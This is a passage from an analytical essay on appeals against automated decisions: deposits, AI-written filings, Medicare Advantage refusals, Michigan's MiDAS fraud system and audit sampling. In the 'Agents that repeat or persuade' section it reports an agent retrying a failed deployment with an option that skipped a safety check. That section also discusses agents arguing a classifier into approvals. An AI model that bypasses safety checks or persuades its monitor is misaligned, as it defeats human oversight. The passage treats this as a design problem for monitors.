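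The operator can respond by raising the deposit. Any amount above €10.53 deters violators who know their chances. Wronged users with €20 at stake now keep appealing until the deposit reaches €80, up from €55, because they also save the €5 worth of effort that writing an appeal used to take. This saving also helps some honest people who were put off by the effort. A wronged user with €5 at stake and an 80% chance of winning would not have put €5 worth of effort into an appeal, but will now file one.

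A higher deposit works less well if the chatbot also tells violators that they have a strong case. With a €20 deposit, a violator with €200 at stake will appeal if they think their chance of winning is above 9%.

### What AI-written filings have done to courts and tribunals

Anthropic's figures on appeals don't show how many were written by chatbots, so the best evidence comes from courts and complaints bodies. In American federal courts, the share of civil cases (excluding prisoners' cases) with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for two decades. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that it reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

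Self-represented cases also produced more paperwork. By mid-2025, they averaged 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days, up 38% from 16.9. If the work of reviewing an appeal rose by the same proportion, reviewing 10,000 free appeals would cost €276,000 instead of €200,000.

Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of complaints and found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. But they call their study descriptive, and Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that it can't prove AI caused the rise in self-represented filings. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts suggests rising consumer debt as another cause. He points to an earlier rise of nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013,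 a period that includes the Great Recession, but the recent increase is several times larger.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared other cases with prisoners' petitions from the same districts, because prisoners presumably have less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in the other cases than in the petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. This comparison rules out causes that affect everyone in a district, such as a change in how clerks record cases, but not consumer debt, which mostly affects people outside prison. There is stronger evidence that AI contributed, because self-representation rose mainly in cases where the plaintiff has to write a long complaint, such as civil rights cases. Small claims in California, which need only a one-page form,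 did not increase. Zhang and colleagues work for an AI company, but their court figures come from public records.

The increase in court filings has not led to more wins. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, looked for stylistic signs of AI in self-represented complaints. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with strong signs and 53.6% of the others, even though the AI-style complaints cited more law. The gap is modest, so most of these filers were not much worse off than people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to be first-time filers, so a few serial litigants are unlikely to explain the increase.

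Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, received 44,039 applications in the first ten months of its 2025–26 year, almost as many as in the whole of the previous record year. In the Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026), its general manager reports this figure and expects the workload to have grown by more than 70% in three years. Dismissal claims used to follow the labour market, but that link broke down at about the time AI tools became popular, according to the Commission's *President's statement*. Preliminary research for the Commission found that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal cases used AI (Shannon and Rothfield, *Drowning in dismissal claims*, 2026). According to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*, the research also found that AI removes effort that used to put some applicants off and that its flattering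 answers inflate applicants' confidence. This inflated confidence would make a deposit fail.

Other bodies report similar growth. Claims against British employers have been free to file since 2017. They rose by 39% in a year, and judges partly blame AI, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* reports that Australia's financial complaints authority received 23% more complaints in early 2026 than a year before. In New Zealand, the financial disputes body FSCL investigated 49% more disputes in 2025/26, but it blames economic hardship as well as AI.

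Caseloads don't inevitably grow. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service says its caseload is returning to historical levels after it took steps to get better evidence with complaints. Withdrawn and abandoned complaints fell from 35% to 18% of the total, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. An AI company could likewise ask for the relevant document at the start, though this would exclude people who don't have it.

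### Making appellants wait

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a way to limit AI-written submissions to patent offices, courts and academic journals without anyone judging their content. Most people could submit as usual. Anyone who exceeded a limit on the number or size of submissions would have to visit an office, show an identity document, wait, show it again and collect a single-use code. The wait might be two hours for a submission at the size limit and sixteen hours for one that scored eight times higher. A chatbot can write 100,000 submissions for almost nothing, but the sender would have to wait for a separate code for each one.

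Naito prefers time to money because some people are thousands of times richer than others, but everyone has the same number of hours. An hour is still worth more to some people than to others. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 closed accounts replaced the deposit with a wait. A violator with €200 at stake expects to gain €10 from an appeal, and a wronged user with €20 at stake expects to gain €16. If everyone valued their time at €12 an hour, a wait of 50 to 80 minutes would deter only the violators. But a wronged user whose time is worth €30 an hour would give up after 32 minutes, while a violator whose time is worth €5 an hour would wait up to two hours.

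Making users wait also takes their time without benefiting the operator. If 1,000 wronged users each waited an hour, they would lose €12,000 worth of time. With a €20 deposit instead, the 200 who lost their appeals would forfeit €4,000, which would help fund the reviews.

Naito admits that waiting is hardest on people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries, while the rich can pay others to wait for them. Waiting also barely deters valuable submissions. If a submission were worth $10,000 and hiring someone to wait cost $30 an hour, a 300-hour wait would cost $9,000 and still be worth paying for. Letting people wait remotely would spare them the journey but make it easier to hire someone to wait in their place. Hardship waivers would help, but someone would have to check them.

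Naito offers this scheme only to show that such a system is possible, and recommends starting with a simple limit on submissions per verified person. For AI accounts, a limit would stop one fraudster from appealing a hundred bans under a hundred names. It would not reduce the 10,000 appeals if each account belonged to a different person, and it would exclude wronged users who have no identity document or won't share one.

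### Agents that repeat or persuade

An agent can ask again after each refusal, or give a reason that makes a forbidden command sound approved, even if nobody told it to cheat. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. That agent wasn't trying to persuade a reviewer, but the same drive to finish a task could lead an agent to argue for an approval it shouldn't get.

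Limits on denials or failed challenges address repeated attempts. To guard against persuasion, Claude Code doesn't show its classifier the agent's arguments. A command is harder to disguise than an argument because the classifier judges what the command does. Hiding a deletion inside a harmless-looking script, for example, should not help.

An honest agent loses the chance to explain its actions to the classifier. Suppose an agent looks up a user's job on a shared computer and then tries to cancel that job. The classifier receives the job number but not the result of the lookup, so it can't check whether the agent found the number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback because results from files and web pages can contain planted instructions. It also tested showing the classifier only the agent's commands, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions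 but blocked some that users had clearly requested.

Whether a reviewer should hear agents' arguments depends on how often they get wrongful blocks reversed and how often they get dangerous commands approved. Suppose agents challenge 1,000 blocks, of which 900 are wrongful and 100 stopped dangerous commands. Hearing the arguments raises the share of wrongful blocks that the reviewer reverses from 60% to 80%. Each extra reversal saves users $10, or $1,800 for all 180. If hearing the arguments also raises the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer approves from 5% to 10%, five more get through. At $500 each, they do $2,500 of damage, which is $700 more than users save.

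A compromise is to let the agent point to evidence but not interpret it. The agent could name the message in which the user gave permission, or ask the reviewer to check who owns the job. The reviewer would then look up the owner itself and receive only a name, which leaves little room for planted instructions. This wouldn't help when the case depends on reasoning, such as why a deletion is safe.

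### Operators that avoid appeals

An operator that hides its appeal form may deter fewer users if AI tools can tell them where to appeal. The European Ombudsman (2026) received 54% more complaints in 2025 and thinks this is partly because AI tools suggest the Ombudsman to people who need help with the EU administration. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that a chatbot can tell a dismissed worker within minutes where to apply and by when, which the Commission's president calls a win for access to justice.

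Operators can meet a deadline for answering appeals by sending template refusals. The developer in Kazakhstan got a generic refusal in under 24 hours, which could mean that nobody considered the appeal or that the company doesn't explain its decisions. Requiring individual wording isn't enough, because a chatbot can write a refusal that looks personal even if nobody has examined the case. The rules could require operators to answer each of the appellant's arguments, but this would encourage users to submit dozens. The Fair Work Commission already receives AI-written notices of appeal with multiple grounds that it has to address. Limiting each appeal to three arguments would keep the work manageable, though someone with a complicated case might leave out their best one.

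Platforms have also kept cases out of Europe's appeals system by describing bans as responses to "behaviour". A right to appeal any loss of access longer than a day would prevent this, but an operator could then impose a series of 23-hour restrictions. The rule should therefore count the total time a user is restricted over, say, a month. Some users would still be unable to appeal a short block that made them miss an important deadline.

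Early reversals are harder to judge because they usually help the appellant. Suppose a monitor mistakes a legitimate type of business for fraud and closes 400 accounts, and 14 of the users appeal. If the operator restores those 14 accounts before a ruling, no reviewer finds that the monitor was wrong about this type of business, and the other 386 users have no precedent to cite. Platforms often reverse decisions early in cases before Europe's outside appeals bodies, but there is no evidence that they do so to avoid precedents. Many may be correcting mistakes. A reviewer could still rule after the operator restores an account, with the operator paying for the review. But the operator would then save less by reversing early, so some wronged users would wait longer to get their accounts back.

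### Reviewers that compete for appellants

Holznagel worries that outside bodies will side with users to attract cases. This concern becomes more serious when AI makes appeals easier to write, because more appeals mean more fees to compete for. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025. Bias could explain this, but the platforms' failure to send evidence could explain it just as well.

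Assigning cases to appeal bodies at random would remove the bodies' reason to please appellants, but it would also stop users from choosing a body that knows their language or specialises in their kind of dispute. Random assignment among suitable bodies would be better, if there are at least two for each type of case.

### Rules against abuse

Europe's bad-faith exception spares people who appeal honestly and lose, but it requires the reviewer to judge the appellant's motive as well as the case. AI makes motives harder to judge. Lipson's *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that Britain's financial ombudsman receives AI-written complaints that cite invented laws. The person who sent one may be lying or may have trusted a chatbot.

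Since October 2026, the Fair Work Commission has required people to disclose their use of AI and check what it wrote. Under a draft form in its *Exposure draft* (2026), those who didn't might have their application dismissed or have to pay costs. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* reports that using AI helped one worker win and cost another $1,230. Rejecting every AI-written appeal would have shut out the worker who won. It would also require a way to recognise such appeals, and Naito cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged more than half of essays by non-native English writers as AI text. An operator would do better to check an appeal's facts than to judge whether its style looks AI-written.

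Article 23 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube imposed 1.52 million. YouTube handled 7.0 million complaints in that period. If each suspension concerned a different person, those people filed fewer than five complaints each on average, which is low for repeat abusers. YouTube may count suspensions differently, or some people may have filed most of their complaints earlier, but the low average is a reason to check whom the rule affects.

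A rule that suspends people for losing appeals can also suspend wronged users, depending on its threshold and how often the reviewer reverses wrongful flags. Suppose an operator suspends anyone who loses three appeals, and the reviewer reverses 80% of wrongful flags. A security tester who appeals 20 wrongful flags has a 79% chance of suspension. If the operator instead suspended people who lose at least four of their first five appeals, it would suspend 98% of violators and fewer than 1% of wronged users. But if the reviewer reversed only 40% of wrongful flags, the same rule would suspend 34% of wronged users. The rule also does little about appeals against account bans, since most people appeal a ban only once and a fraudster can return under a new name.

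Raising the deposit after each failed appeal has the same weakness. If the deposit starts at €20 and doubles each time, it reaches €80 after two failures, and a wronged user with €20 at stake then has no reason to appeal again. A fraudster can avoid the increase by opening a new account for each appeal and paying €20 each time.

Published statistics can expose operators that reject almost every appeal, but only if the figures are complete. The large platforms that disclosed outcomes for the second half of 2025 reversed 39% of the internal complaints they decided. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without disclosing their outcomes. Including them would put the overall reversal rate anywhere from 28%, if Google Search reversed none, to 56%, if it reversed all of them.

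Even complete figures can mislead honest users. If all 10,000 users appeal, the published overturn rate is 12.5%. A wronged user with €20 at stake who mistook that for their own chance of winning would not risk a €20 deposit. Publishing separate rates for each type of ban would give users a better idea of their chances, but would also show violators which kinds of appeal succeed most often.

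## What about wrongful flags that nobody appeals?

A cost rule can influence only people who are deciding whether to appeal. Making appeals free or compensating winners does nothing for users who never see the notice, can't read it or don't know they may object.

An operator may also mistake a low number of appeals for evidence that its monitor is accurate. Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If 40% of the wrongly flagged users and 2% of the violators appeal, the operator receives 39 appeals. It would also receive 39 if 390 of the flags were wrong, 10% of the wrongly flagged users appealed and no violators did.

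The overturn rate can also overstate how many flags are wrong. In the first case, a perfect reviewer would reverse 20 of the 39 appealed verdicts, or 51%, although only 5% of the flags were wrong. This happens because wrongly flagged users were more likely to appeal than violators. A lower fee doesn't solve this selective labels problem.

### Refused treatments in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage is the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Its members need the insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation, before some treatments. Insurers made 52.8 million of these decisions in 2024 and refused 4.1 million requests at least in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Only 11.5% of the refusals led to an appeal, but insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

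Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals. That is the error rate if every other refusal was right, but if the others were wrong as often as the appealed ones, another 2.9 million should have been reversed. KFF cautions that a reversal may only mean that the first request lacked some paperwork.

The appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while the overturn rate stayed above 80%. If people had been appealing only the clearest mistakes, we would expect the extra appeals to be weaker and the overturn rate to fall. Because it didn't, many of the refusals that nobody appealed would probably also have been overturned, though the refusals themselves may have changed over those years.

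Appeal rates also varied widely between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser's refusals may have been better justified, since its members won only 51% of their appeals. But Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, and its doctors may be less inclined to challenge the insurer they work with.

### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan is a rare case where someone later checked the verdicts that nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Those it accused had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

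One of its methods was to average a person's quarterly income over every week of the quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job. MiDAS would calculate an income of $500 a week, so their truthful report of earning nothing in the last eight weeks would look like a lie.

*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, sets out the procedure as the plaintiffs described it. Michigan's system sent a questionnaire to the person's online benefits account, which many people had stopped using. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days was found to have committed fraud by default. They then had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. Europe's system for social media instead puts the risk of default on the platform, which can lose if it doesn't respond.

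The agency later rechecked 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 43,928 of them, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan. The breakdown below comes from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), except for the last percentage. That percentage comes from a state audit summarised in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), and may cover a slightly different set of cases.

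| Fraud findings | Cases | Share not upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by computer, no appeal | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to staff, no appeal | 22,589 | 44% |
| Resolved through appeals | 4,955 | About 92% |

Most people who didn't appeal had been wrongly flagged, though the share was higher among those who did. If the 92% applies to all 4,955 appeals, people appealed about 9% of the wrong findings and 2% of the correct ones. More than 90% of the wrong findings would have stood if the state had relied on appeals alone.

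"Wrong" here means the agency withdrew the fraud accusation. In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to deceive anyone. The 92% also includes cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency.

Many accounts give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from the first 22,427 cases the agency rechecked. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them were not fraud. If those cases were among the 40,195, only about 74% of the rest were wrong. The first batch evidently wasn't typical, so a partial check needs to use a random sample.

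### How the errors came to light, and who paid

The people who did appeal helped expose the problem. Government Technology reports that judges' rulings in individual appeals, and internal records the agency had to release, pointed to a fault in the data behind the accusations. Lawyers for the accused also discovered that the state couldn't produce evidence for its claims (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The state audit followed in 2016 and found that many people had never been notified (Michigan Public, 2016). A settlement in a federal lawsuit then required the agency to review every case the computer had decided.

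The state, and so its taxpayers, eventually paid most of the bill. It refunded $20.8 million after the review and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. According to Bridge Michigan, about 3,200 people shared the settlement, or roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. A court had ruled that only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 could join the lawsuit, because it had to be filed within six months of the loss (State of Michigan, 2022).

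The accused had meanwhile borne the cost for years, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt. Carr notes that many spent their refunds on legal fees for their appeals. Even a prompt appeal didn't always help. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how Grant Bauserman contested a $19,910 bill on time, but the agency still seized his tax refund. The agency cancelled the accusation three weeks after he sued. Teddy Broe missed the appeal deadline because the notices went to an online account he no longer used.

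### Who appeals?

The best evidence comes from American health insurance, where richer people appeal more. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study of 51,299 claims that private insurers refused between 2017 and 2019. Patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, were less likely to contest a refusal and less likely to win. The gap in success rates was modest. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) gives reversal rates of about 48% for low-income households and 52% for those earning over $100,000.

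The same study found no link between education and appealing. The researchers couldn't tell whether the patient or the doctor had contested a refusal, so the doctor's office may have mattered more than the patient's schooling. A user who loses an AI account has no doctor's office to help, and the user's education could therefore matter more.

Minority patients in the study contested fewer refusals but won more often when they did, perhaps because some contested only obvious mistakes. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) found that minority homeowners in Cook County, which includes Chicago, also appealed their property taxes less, but they won less often and received smaller reductions. In Memphis, institutional investors, which rent out many properties, appealed about six times as often as homeowners, according to *Constructing Public Rent* (McCanless, 2025).

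Many people don't appeal because they don't know they can or because they expect to lose. About half of privately insured adults who reported a coverage denial appealed it, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*. The others often thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted that they had the right to one, or weren't sure whom to contact. In an earlier survey, Gupta (2024) found that over half of low-income adults who didn't challenge a medical bill they disagreed with didn't know their rights or whom to contact. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), a survey of 1,340 adults, found that people who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to file one.

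There is less evidence on whether language barriers reduce appeals. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) warns that people with limited English may not understand notices about their benefits, and that agencies rely too much on machine translation. Both problems would plausibly reduce appeals, but the Commission doesn't count the appeals lost. An AI company could measure the effect by comparing appeal rates among users who receive notices in different languages.

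Some of these gaps are inexpensive to narrow. Nathan and co-authors found in a field experiment on property tax appeals that the effort of filing deters people, and they suggest low-cost help for disadvantaged groups. An operator could put a one-click appeal in the notice, in the user's own language, though this would make appealing easier for violators too.

### Huq's case against individual appeals

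Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that a right to have a person review each decision would do much good. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he concludes that accuracy, participation, reasoned treatment and wider social harms all fail to justify a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

Huq applies this to appeals in his Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. He cites a long line of research, begun by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which human review of even simple statistical predictions tended to add mistakes. He also expects better-off people to appeal more. If wealthy parents contest correct exam grades and fallible reviewers raise some of them, the total number of errors goes up, while grades that were too high stay uncorrected because those students won't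 complain.

The accuracy argument is weaker when the user brings new evidence to an appeal. Huq points out that 44% of MiDAS findings were wrong even when staff were involved, but those staff were handling cases the computer had already flagged. In 72% of the findings involving staff that the agency had reversed by May 2017, it had averaged quarterly wages in the same way, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An appellant with weekly payslips could have corrected that.

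His point about inequality is stronger. Suppose a monitor wrongly closes 100 accounts belonging to large firms and 100 belonging to individuals. If half the firms and a tenth of the individuals appeal, and the reviewer reverses 80% of those closures, 40 firms and 8 individuals get their accounts back. Most of the remaining errors then affect individuals. But no individual is worse off than before, because accounts, unlike university places, aren't scarce. Individuals would be harmed if the operator treated the appeals as a complete list of its mistakes and fixed only the ones that affect firms.

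*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to contest decisions, alongside system-wide regulation. Part of the case for this is dignity, since someone accused of fraud has an interest in answering the accusation even if an audit would show that the system is accurate on average. Appeals can also reveal errors that an audit misses, because an auditor who sees only the operator's records doesn't have the payslip or contract that shows the flag was wrong. In Michigan, the full review came only after individuals had appealed and sued.

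### Auditing a random sample

An operator can estimate its error rate by reviewing a random sample of flags as though the users had appealed. If it checks 1,000 flags and finds 50 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, and the 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in the sampling, is roughly 3.7% to 6.5%. The precision depends almost entirely on the sample size, so 1,000 checks are about as informative for ten million flags as for 100,000. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks.

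At $20 a review, the audit costs $20,000, compared with about $8 million for deciding all of Anthropic's appeals from early 2026. If an audit of that period's 11.4 million bans had found a 5% error rate, between 420,000 and 740,000 bans would have been wrongful, at least ten times the 42,000 that Anthropic reversed.

However, audits are a poor way to restore individual accounts. This one costs $400 for each error it finds, compared with about $190 for each reversal through Anthropic's appeals at the same assumed price. The audit is more useful when it uncovers a cause that many errors share. If 20 of the 50 errors came from one fault, correcting it could help about 2% of all the accounts the monitor had flagged, or about 228,000.

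Auditors' mistakes can distort the count when wrongful flags are rare. If 50 of 1,000 sampled flags are wrongful, auditors who recognise 80% of those but also call 2% of the correct flags wrong would report 59 errors. Auditors should also ask the users in the sample for their side, which costs more but adds facts that the logs lack. Small groups need separate samples, because 1,000 random flags might include only a handful in a less common language.

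An audit also makes it possible to charge an operator for errors that nobody appeals. If a wrongful flag does €50 of harm, an operator that makes a million flags, 5% of them wrongful, would owe €2.5 million. Hiding the appeal form wouldn't reduce the bill. Sampling error would make the bill uncertain by about €700,000 either way, though this should average out over repeated audits.

### Correcting verdicts without waiting for an appeal

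An operator could review its most severe verdicts even when nobody appeals. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans at $20 each would cost $228 million, which is hard to justify if most of the accounts belong to spammers. Reviewing only 100,000 bans of long-standing paying customers would cost $2 million. Michigan now forbids fraud findings based only on computer-identified discrepancies, but the 44% reversal rate in cases with staff involvement shows that involving a person isn't enough to prevent wrongful findings.

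When one appeal succeeds, the operator can also look for similar cases. In the earlier example, where 400 businesses were mistaken for fraudsters and only 14 appealed, reopening every case would cost $8,000. A reversal sometimes depends on a document that applies to only one user, so the operator could first check 20 similar accounts for $400. If it found no errors among them, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the group were wrongly flagged. An error rate near 14% may still be too high if the penalty was a permanent ban.

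Group claims can help people whose losses are too small to pursue alone, including some who never appealed. But Michigan's class action took nearly nine years and covered a small fraction of those accused. In a separate suit against the system's suppliers and several officials, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), the federal court refused to let five plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. OpenAI's terms rule out class actions, so its users would depend on the company or a regulator to find and correct the cases that nobody appeals.
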